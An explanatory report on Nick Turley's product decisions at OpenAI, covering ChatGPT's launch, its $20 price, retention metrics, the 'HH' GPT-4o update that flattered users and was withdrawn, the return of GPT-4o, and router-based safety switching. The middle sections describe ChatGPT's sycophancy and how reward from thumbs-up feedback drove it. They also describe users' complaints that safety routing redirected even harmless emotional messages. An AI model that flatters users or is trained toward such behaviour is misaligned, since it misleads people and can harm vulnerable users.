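# Nick Turley and the product decisions behind ChatGPT

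## How Turley came to run ChatGPT, 2022 to early 2025

Nick Turley is a product manager at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He was in the small group that released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he ran the product until May 2026, when OpenAI moved him to its enterprise products in a reorganisation. He was responsible for ChatGPT's features, default model and price, and had some say in how it talks. OMR's *Nick Turley*, a speaker page for a German marketing festival, describes him as in charge of all of OpenAI's "user-facing product teams".

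ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and more than 900 million by the spring of 2026, so Turley's choices affected many people. Much of what outsiders know about his reasons comes from his own interviews, a few posts and a one-day court appearance. He has also said that OpenAI builds ChatGPT to help users reach their own goals and has no interest in holding their attention, a claim that people can check against events. "We don't care at all how much time you spend in the product," he said in August 2025.

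Turley grew up in Itzehoe, in northern Germany, moved to the United States after high school and studied philosophy and computer science at Brown University. He then held product jobs at Dropbox and the grocery delivery company Instacart. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reports that he joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help it develop products that would make money. OpenAI was still mostly a research lab then, and Turley remembers his first task as fixing the blinds, "or something like that".

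### A demo with an end date

In August 2025, Turley gave his longest account of ChatGPT's launch to Lenny Rachitsky on Lenny's Podcast, in the episode *Nick Turley*. OpenAI's main product in 2022 was an API, a service that lets other companies build its models into their own software. The API frustrated the team that ran it. Every change to a model broke customers' apps, so OpenAI couldn't experiment quickly, and end users' complaints reached it only through the developers. The team wanted its own product, mainly to learn from.

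Around the time OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a group of volunteers held a hackathon to see what they could make with it. Nearly everyone's idea was some version of a "super assistant", one AI that would help with any task, and the code behind ChatGPT is still called SA Server. Some prototypes were narrower, such as a bot that joined meetings and a coding tool, but testers kept trying to use them for other things. After a couple of months the group gave up on specialised tools and decided to release something open-ended to find out what people wanted.

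ChatGPT became public ten days after that decision. Turley said in the interview that the hackathon happened much earlier, and that the research that taught models to follow instructions and hold a conversation took far longer. This corrects *Inside ChatGPT*, Rachitsky's page accompanying the episode, which says a hackathon team shipped ChatGPT in just ten days.

The first version didn't save past chats, which was users' first complaint. It was called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until the night before its release. Developers had already had access to GPT-3.5 for at least six months, and Turley thinks any of them could have built something like ChatGPT. He attributes much of its success to the free access and simple interface. The team released it just before the holidays, expecting to collect the data and wind it down when they came back. Turley recalls assuming that the dashboard was broken, then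 that the craze would pass, and then noticing that people kept coming back for reasons he didn't understand.

He told much the same story that month to Alex Heath of The Verge, calling ChatGPT a "throwaway prototype" in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. Both accounts come from an interested party almost three years after the event. Still, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, also describe the launch as a "slapdash demonstration". The story supports Turley's case about attention, at least for 2022, because a team that expected to switch the product off in the new year had little reason to tune it to keep people hooked.

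### How the price became $20

In its first weeks, ChatGPT kept going down because too many people were using it, and OpenAI needed a way to turn some of them away. A subscription would do that by separating people who really wanted the product from those who were merely curious. Turley called someone he respected on pricing but didn't have time to use most of the advice. Instead, he posted a Google Form on the chat platform Discord with four questions from the top Google result about pricing.

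The questions come from a standard method, the Van Westendorp survey. Respondents say at what price a product would be a bargain, start to seem expensive, be too expensive to consider, and be so cheap that they would doubt its quality. The points where the answers cross give a range of acceptable prices. OpenAI had been debating a slightly higher price but settled on $20 a month, which many competitors then copied. Turley says a press article the next morning marvelled at the genius of the team's four questions. He tells the story as a warning against reading too much intention into what OpenAI does.

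It is also a reason to be careful with one of Turley's arguments. He told Heath that the business model was "deeply aligned" with users because the product is free, people who like it subscribe, and OpenAI gains nothing by keeping anyone in a conversation. By his own account, OpenAI chose subscriptions to ration computing capacity and noticed the alignment afterwards. When the $20 plan had attracted too many subscribers to ration capacity, OpenAI added a $200 plan for features it could not run for everyone.

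This incentive may be real even if nobody planned it, but it was never a founding commitment and directly reached only some users. Turley put the number of subscribers at about 20 million in August 2025, or roughly 3 per cent of weekly users.

### Release first, then watch

Turley concluded from the launch that a team should release early, watch closely and fix problems as they appear. Product managers normally know what a product will do before release and are unsure only whether people will like it. He argues that with a language model they also have to guess what it will do, because many of its abilities show up only when large numbers of people try it. His example is Code Interpreter, a feature that lets ChatGPT write and run programs. OpenAI shipped it unpolished, saw what people used it for, and improved it into a tool for data analysis.

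Turley therefore pushed for speed, since a team learns nothing by waiting. For a while he ran a daily meeting with everyone who had to approve a release. He asked whether projects were "maximally accelerated" so often that the phrase became a pink Slack emoji in Comic Sans. He makes an exception for safety. He told Rachitsky that new frontier models need a slow, rigorous process in which testers attack the model, outsiders give their views and OpenAI documents the risks.

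That line is hard to draw. In the same interview, Turley said that with ChatGPT there is "no distinction between the model and the product", so OpenAI should revise the model as it would any software, ideally every day. A change to the personality of a model already in use, such as the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, therefore belongs in both the fast category and the careful one.

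When a company tests a feature by releasing it, a wrong guess harms users. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI let people who shared a conversation tick a box that made it discoverable on Google. Some ticked it without understanding what it did, and fairly intimate chats turned up in search results, so OpenAI withdrew the feature. Turley called it "a perfectly good idea" but said it had needed more thought about people who do things by accident.

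What a company learns from its users also depends on what it looks for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, as disturbing conversations with ChatGPT multiplied, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Yet in 2020, before ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff had argued over Replika, an app built on the company's technology, whose users fell in love with their chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The company already knew that people could become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, even though, as Turley persuasively argues, nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose one.

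### Counting who comes back

At first, OpenAI had little of the data it needed to observe its users. Turley's first hire after the launch was a data scientist, because every user he spoke to gave a different reason for liking the product. In early 2023, OpenAI contracted an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month.

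Counting users "was controversial at the time," Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Researchers had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and he recalls colleagues asking why it would matter whether anyone used the product. Consumer companies routinely count users, and it is hard to find out whether a product helps without doing so, but the count also gives a team a number to try to raise.

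Turley says the number he watches is retention, the share of people still using ChatGPT after, say, three months. This is a fair way to tell a useful product from a novelty. It differs from time spent, because someone who asks one question a week for a year counts as fully retained. Rachitsky quoted circulating figures of about 90 per cent after one month and 80 per cent after six. Turley would not confirm them, but called the real figures "really exciting".

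Retention does not settle the question of attention, however. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick, and returning daily is much closer to a habit than returning quarterly. Turley credited about a third of the improvement in retention to new capabilities such as search and memory, another third to ordinary product work such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in, and the rest to improving the model itself, including the work of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and personality. OpenAI knew that personality brought people back, though a chatbot with a better manner may simply be a better assistant.

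### The Google trial and the strategy document

On 22 April 2025 Turley testified in Washington in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled the year before that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and this trial was held to decide the remedy. The Justice Department, which called Turley as a witness, wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and share search data with rivals.

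The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) describes his testimony in some detail. It is a brief by one side, but it cites the transcript by page and line. OpenAI had asked Google in 2024 for access to its search results so that ChatGPT could base answers on current web pages, and Google had declined. OpenAI had "significant quality issues" with the providers it used instead. Turley testified that Google's data "would allow us to build a better index faster", according to Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025). He said the super assistant was still an aspiration. OpenAI stood to gain from the remedies he was supporting.

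Asked whether OpenAI would seek to buy Chrome, Turley answered, "Yes, we would, as would many other parties," as quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI would buy Google’s Chrome browser, ChatGPT chief says* (2025). Other outlets made OpenAI sound more eager. SiliconANGLE ran the headline *OpenAI says it would jump at the chance to buy Chrome* (2025), and in Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote that the company would "happily scoop up" the browser.

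Four months later Turley complained to Heath that the press had taken the statement "horribly out of context". He said his full answer was that many parties would consider buying Chrome if it came up for sale, and OpenAI would as well. He has a point about "jump at the chance". But his paraphrase is softer than his testimony, because he said "yes, we would" when asked whether OpenAI would seek to buy Chrome, not whether it would consider it. Just before that answer in the transcript, he imagined "very, very deep integrations" between ChatGPT and Chrome. The plain headline that OpenAI would buy Chrome was close to what he said. The matter lapsed on 2 September 2025, when the court rejected a forced sale (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, 2025).

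The same case produced a more useful piece of evidence, a heavily redacted internal paper from late 2024 called "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy". Turley confirmed to Heath that he wrote it. It shows what he told colleagues, rather than the public, he wanted from ChatGPT. The Verge published long extracts in *ChatGPT’s goal is to be a ‘super assistant’*. The plan for the first half of 2025 was to start turning ChatGPT into an assistant that "knows you, understands what you care about" and can do whatever a capable, trustworthy person with a computer could do.

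Most of Turley's examples are errands, such as finding a home, contacting a lawyer or managing a calendar. An assistant that does these well saves its user time, which fits his public claim. But he also wrote that ChatGPT should "help you with all of your life", and that it should help you "reflect and wind down" on solitary walks, which people don't take to save time. The Verge took the paper to mean that OpenAI wanted people to see ChatGPT as a companion as well as a tool. The Decoder went further in an article titled *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*.

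By August 2025 Turley had grown wary of the word "assistant", partly because it suggested a person. Yet he told Rachitsky that "building a relationship with this technology" was incredibly important. He meant this in a practical sense, since even a brilliant stranger with every tool would make a poor intern until they knew the person they worked for.

In the strategy paper, Turley also counted it as an advantage that "we don't rely on ads, giving us flexibility on what to build", but warned that "growth and revenue won't line up forever". So he already expected that the independence he later gave as a reason to trust ChatGPT would be hard to keep.

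Sources disagree about when he took charge. According to his LinkedIn profile, as OMR quotes it, he led ChatGPT "from launch", and Heath agrees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that he became head of ChatGPT in 2025. At the time of the trial, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executive Says His Company and Many Others Would Buy Chrome Browser* gave his title as "Head of Product, ChatGPT"; by August he was "Head of ChatGPT". He probably led the product work from the start and received the broader title in 2025, though newspapers used the two titles loosely and no exact date is public. Even then he shared control. A later profile in The Information calls him "one of the key managers" behind ChatGPT's look and feel. Whatever his title was, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he was overseeing the flattering update, which OpenAI released three days after his testimony.

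## The flattering GPT-4o update and the aim stated afterwards, April to August 2025

In April 2025, Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users got by default. OpenAI had been adjusting the model's personality and helpfulness since its release in May 2024. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. A month later, OpenAI released the update, which flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

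### Choosing HH

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, with slightly different training recipes. They wanted a model that was better at science and coding and had more intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. One version, which staff called HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

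HH then went through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team ran the check and thought HH felt off, according to one of its members. It did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter or agree with people instead of being accurate or frank.

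OpenAI gave a milder account in its post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Some testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true, because OpenAI also admitted that staff had been discussing GPT-4o's sycophancy "for a while", and the Slack channel may not have counted as testing. But if the employees are right, OpenAI released HH despite a specific objection from the team best placed to make it, not just a vague unease.

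OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between good test results and the subjective doubts of its expert testers, and launched the update because the users who tried the model liked it. It called this "the wrong call". Turley was in charge of the update, but neither account names the person who made the decision, so there is no public evidence that he personally overruled the testers.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring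 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", but Altman, the company's chief executive, seemed to think it flattered people too much as well. He wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI restored GG instead of an earlier version because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

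### What went wrong in training

The fault lay in how OpenAI trained the model. After showing a model examples of ideal responses, the company uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight given to each signal determines which kinds of answer the model learns to give.

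For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, so training favours the frank answer. If an added thumbs signal of equal weight gives the frank answer 4 points and the flattering one 9, the totals become 12 and 15. Training then favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

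OpenAI's early assessment was that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, which had each looked good alone but together weakened the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback, while the model designer Aidan McLaughlin pointed to the system message that came with the release. They could both be right, since training sets a model's tendencies and a system message can strengthen or restrain them.

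The safety tests that could stop an OpenAI release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before a release, even though its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

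The danger of sycophancy was well known in the field. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Anthropic's researchers also found that year that training on human feedback does not remove sycophancy and "may actively incentivize models to retain it", according to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI then added more human feedback without a test for sycophancy.

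The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would announce even subtle changes, because it had expected this one to go almost unnoticed. The promise to block releases matters most, because under that rule the testers' doubts could have stopped HH. In April, those doubts were treated as one opinion to weigh against favourable numbers.

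### What Turley has said about the update

Turley's remarks are mainly about the fix. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room on the Monday, he thought, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." Other employees, most of them anonymous, gave the accounts of the daily-return figures, the Slack channel and the overruled warning.

On 1 July Turley discussed the update on OpenAI's podcast, in *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025), with Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen explained the thumbs-up problem and said that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the flattery, which OpenAI "picked out fairly early". Turley called the incident an important lesson and said, "I'm proud of how we acted on it." Neither mentioned in that exchange that OpenAI's own testers had raised doubts before the release.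 OpenAI could have acted before users saw the model, though it did move fast once they complained and published an unusually frank explanation.

Turley said on Lenny's Podcast in August that the update had made ChatGPT more likely to say things that sound good in the moment, such as telling someone they were right to break up with their boyfriend. People could laugh about the compliments, but he thought optimising a model for the wrong thing was "really dangerous". He said OpenAI now measured sycophancy with every release and that GPT-5, which came out the day after the recording, did better. He referred listeners to the post-mortem for the full story, and it does mention the testers' doubts.

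He also suggested judging such failures by asking whether the bad behaviour is a bug or part of the design, and he called the flattery a bug. It went against OpenAI's stated rules, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone there set out to build a flatterer. But the process that chose HH worked as designed. OpenAI compared versions partly by how people used them, and it confirms that its A/B tests looked at "usage patterns" as well as ratings. It found a version that users liked and returned to, and released it. Choosing models this way can produce a flattering one even if nobody wants it.

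### The aim OpenAI published in August

On 4 August, OpenAI set out its aim for ChatGPT in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The post is unsigned, but Turley told both Rachitsky and Heath that he had spent a lot of time on it. He said the incident had pushed OpenAI to spell out its point of view.

OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT should help people make progress, learn something or solve a problem, "and then get back to your life". It said its goal was for users to do what they came for, not to hold their attention, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. For example, the new ChatGPT agent could book a doctor's appointment or sort an inbox while its user was elsewhere. The company also said it had changed how it used feedback since April and was trying to measure usefulness over the long term.

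From the day of the statement, people in long sessions saw a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI was also preparing ChatGPT to help people think through big personal decisions without deciding for them. If someone asked whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT was meant to ask questions and weigh the pros and cons.

OpenAI had consulted more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners. They helped write criteria for judging long, complicated conversations. This gave OpenAI a better way to grade ChatGPT's answers, but it doesn't mean the doctors endorsed the product. When Turley defended the policy on The Verge's Decoder podcast on 14 August, he described them as "over 90 experts" and spoke of a large number of mental health professionals.

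OpenAI ended the statement with a test of whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. Turley gave Heath a more demanding version, saying he wanted to be able to recommend ChatGPT "unequivocally and with confidence" to a relative who was struggling, perhaps after a breakup. Heath suggested that ChatGPT did not yet meet this standard. Turley replied that he didn't know whether he could say that, but that the product had sometimes fallen short. In the August post, OpenAI had said more plainly that it was still working towards an unequivocal yes.

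Turley said that refusing to discuss personal troubles would be "the easy way out" and would abandon people who have nobody else to talk to. On Lenny's Podcast he said that large technology companies usually avoid risky uses, and that OpenAI should pursue them and make them good. That position is reasonable, because a refusal can also hurt someone. But a company that invites people to bring it their worst moments takes on more responsibility than one that sells a writing tool, and OpenAI had only recently started testing for flattery.

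### What a subscription rewards

Turley's main reason for trusting OpenAI is its subscription model, which he thinks gives the company no reason to keep users talking. He likes to quote the saying "show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome", which he and Rachitsky attributed to the investor Charlie Munger. He told Heath that social media companies feel a conflict between their business interests and doing the right thing. He saw no such conflict in ChatGPT.

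He is right about time spent. A subscriber on a flat monthly price pays the same for ten minutes as for ten hours, and the ten hours cost OpenAI more in computing. A social network that sells advertising, by contrast, earns more the longer people stay. In his examples of writing a dreaded email or analysing a spreadsheet, both the user and OpenAI are better off if the task takes fewer exchanges.

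But subscribers have to keep renewing, and people rarely cancel something they use every day. Turley also described the free users to Heath as "a funnel" from which OpenAI could win paying customers, so the company also gains when they come back. In the August statement, right after playing down time spent, OpenAI acknowledged that it watches whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly", because it sees returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

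It often does show that, but people also return to things that flatter them, keep them company or have become a compulsion, and a count of returning users doesn't show why they came back. HH is the best evidence available, because people in the trial came back more often to a version that OpenAI soon judged harmful enough to withdraw. Although no advertiser was paying for their time, the business measure favoured a model that the people responsible for ChatGPT's manner had misgivings about, which is the kind of conflict Turley said his company didn't have.

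Turley could answer that he cares about whether people are still using ChatGPT after three months, and that they may have tired of flattery by then. Chen also doubted that flattery was good for users in the long run. Nobody has published figures that would settle this. But OpenAI releases updates every few months and can't wait three months for the result of each trial, so it has to rely on a quicker measure, such as how many users return each day, and in April that measure was misleading.

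The argument was also only as durable as the business model, and OpenAI later added advertising.

### The heaviest users

OpenAI already had evidence about heavy ChatGPT users from its first research into how the chatbot affects users' emotional lives, which it carried out with the MIT Media Lab. The main results were available by late March 2025, a month before HH.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) collected 4,076 survey responses from users of ChatGPT's voice mode, 1,743 of them from especially heavy users. Only a minority of either the heavy users or the others thought of ChatGPT as a friend. The researchers also used software, rather than human readers, to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations. Most users' conversations contained hardly any. Among about 6,000 heavy users, it was concentrated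 in roughly a tenth of them, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

The second part was an experiment, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

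The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst average results on all four measures. At a given amount of use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages faded among heavy users.

This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed anyone, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants chose how long to chat. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more, though the link was weak, and Fang and colleagues took each person's earlier answers into account. Still, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both chat more and feel lonelier without the chatbot causing either. The experiment had no group that went without a chatbot, lasted only four weeks and relied on self-reports. Well over half of the 2,539 recruits did not finish. The researchers wrote that they "cannot establish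 causation".

The study could also have missed harm for other reasons. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The experiment also took place in the autumn of 2024, so it involved neither GG nor HH.

People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Speaking may take longer than typing, and the gap between the two voices is small. But the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the way a chatbot talks probably affects how long people use it, whether or not its maker intends that.

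The study gave OpenAI a good reason to monitor users at the extremes, because an average over hundreds of millions of people can look good while a small group does badly. When retention is the measure of success, a dependent user counts as a success. Break reminders are at least aimed at the right group, although a person can dismiss one with a click.

By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits at the time. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, had sued in August. He died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT "more supportive in moments of crisis".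 Altman said serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of users, those in mentally fragile states. Mental health professionals told the reporters that this might understate the risk, since studies suggest 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

Later tests support Turley's claim that GPT-5 was an improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems and giving suitable advice, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT lab also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but it still responded poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.

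## GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement, and automatic model choice

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Until then, subscribers had chosen a model from a menu, the model picker. Altman called it a "very confusing mess" in a briefing, Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 became the default for all logged-in users, and most lost access to GPT-4o and the other older models when they received it. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could choose only between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, a slower version that reasons at length before answering. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan kept the older models.

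Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Heath later read Turley some of the Reddit comments. One person wrote, "I lost my friend overnight," and another was scared to talk to GPT-5 because it felt like cheating. VentureBeat reports that the software that chooses between models was broken at launch and sent prompts to the wrong one, so some people were comparing GPT-4o with a GPT-5 that wasn't working properly.

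OpenAI relented within days, letting Plus subscribers restore GPT-4o in the settings over the weekend of 9 and 10 August, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On Tuesday 12 August, GPT-4o returned to the model picker by default for all paid users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Free users did not get it back.

### "A product, not a set of models"

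Turley explained the decision to Heath on The Verge's Decoder podcast, four days after the launch. He said it "definitely wasn't a cost thing" and that OpenAI had long wanted to make ChatGPT simpler, because most of its users don't follow AI news and find it tiring to work out which model suits a question. "They're coming for a product, not a set of models," he said. His ideal was Apple's macOS, which is simple for most people but lets experts change almost anything.

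Turley said he had misjudged who the power users were. OpenAI had insisted on keeping the old models for Pro subscribers because it expected its power users to be on that plan, and it hadn't realised how many were on cheaper ones.

Turley's wish for simplicity is easy to believe, but his denial about cost is harder to check. He acknowledged in the same interview that old models cost money to serve, and OpenAI restricted GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers because it was short of processors. The people who kept the full menu in August were paying ten times as much as Plus subscribers. That fits Turley's account of misjudging where the power users were, but a company that was also trying to save computing capacity would have made the same choice.

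Turley was also surprised that people felt so strongly about one model rather than ChatGPT as a whole. He had thought GPT-5 answered much of the criticism of GPT-4o, including of its manner. Yet Altman had just written on X that OpenAI had been closely tracking attachment to particular models for about a year. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT*, concluded that Turley had only recently begun to ask why people felt this way. That is a little harsh, since Turley also said OpenAI had been watching for over-reliance and worrying about it. But if the company was tracking attachment to individual models, it should have expected trouble when it removed the most popular one overnight.

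On 14 August, Altman, Turley and other executives took questions from ten reporters at a dinner in San Francisco. "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," Altman said. OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome a better model and had not considered people with "parasocial" relationships (one-sided emotional bonds) with GPT-4o. Altman thought they were a very small percentage of users. He said he himself had felt "not an ounce" of grief for the model.

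Turley talked mostly about power users, who want control over their tools, while Altman talked about people who had lost something like a friend. Someone who prefers GPT-4o for drafting fiction needs a setting to select it, but it is much less clear what someone who calls it their only friend needs. Turley told Heath that he had not wanted to build this kind of attachment into ChatGPT. He called it "a side effect" and said OpenAI was studying it.

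### Why bring it back?

Heath asked why OpenAI would pay to run an old model when usage was still growing. Turley answered that data can hide how the most committed users feel, and that "very near-term, metrics-driven decisions" usually ruin a product. The decision to restore the model is evidence in his favour, because OpenAI took on a cost that its metrics did not immediately justify. But that evidence is weakened because the protesters included customers who could cancel their subscriptions, and OpenAI restored the model only for paying customers.

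GPT-4o was also more flattering than GPT-5, by OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document published at the launch, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of test messages, against 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5, where lower is better. OpenAI had used scores of this kind as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the new model could be expected to do well on them. More convincing evidence comes from early trials with real users, in which sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones.

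In August, OpenAI gave paying users back GPT-4o, a model it knew to be more sycophantic, because they asked for it. One can defend that as respect for adults' choices, but it is different from serving people's long-term goals, which Turley described as ChatGPT's purpose in the same interview.

Turley hoped to make GPT-4o unnecessary. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Turley liked Robot, which is terse and emotionless, but guessed that many people would want something warmer. On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5's default manner warmer, with small remarks such as "Good question", and said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It added more preset personalities in November and separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis in December.

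Turley told Heath that if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, it would aim to tell users in advance when and how that would happen, as it already did for developers and enterprise customers. He had no date in mind and said he would love to keep the model if there was no major reason to drop it. Altman went further on X and promised "plenty of notice".

### How the router chooses

The simplicity Turley wanted depended on a router, software that selected which model answered each message. According to the system card, GPT-5 in ChatGPT had a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for hard ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, the request's complexity, any need for tools such as web search, and what the user said they wanted. A request for a synonym would normally go to the fast model. A complicated question about inheritance law might go to the reasoning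 model, as might a simpler one if the user added "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over.

OpenAI keeps training the router on when users switch models by hand, which answers they prefer and whether answers are correct. The first two signals reflect what users like, the sort of evidence that had favoured the flattering update in April. The company can check them against correctness.

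The simpler design lasted five days. On 12 August, as well as GPT-4o, OpenAI offered users a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5, and let subscribers switch on a longer list of older models. Turley told Heath he generally hated adding a setting just because people couldn't agree, but he thought this was a fair way to keep things simple for "the 90 percent" and give a vocal minority of power users "exactly what they want".

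### Switching models for safety

Within weeks OpenAI was using the router to override that minority's choice of model. On 2 September, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Its tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to prompt into breaking them.

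Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Turley responded that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such moments. It decided this message by message, and would say which model was active if the user asked. On 3 October OpenAI began sending sensitive messages meant for GPT-4o to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model it had trained to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did, so that users would get a quicker answer.

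Suppose a Plus subscriber selects GPT-4o in mid-October and asks for help with a poem for a sister's birthday. GPT-4o writes a draft. The subscriber thanks it and adds that this is why they would rather talk to an AI than to real people. The router may treat that message as a sign of emotional reliance and send it to GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI has published a sample answer to a nearly identical remark, in which ChatGPT replies warmly but explains that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". The subscriber then asks for a better rhyme in the second verse, and GPT-4o answers again. The tone has changed for one message, and ChatGPT doesn't explain why unless the subscriber asks.

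Paying users objected to getting a different model from the one they had picked. The Decoder, a German technology news site unrelated to The Verge's podcast, reported that one user had found in a technical review that the system redirected even harmless emotional or personal messages and questions about the model's persona. Users called this patronising and complained that they couldn't see when or why messages were redirected. The site also noted that the scope had grown from "acute distress" in OpenAI's announcement to anything sensitive or emotional in Turley's post.

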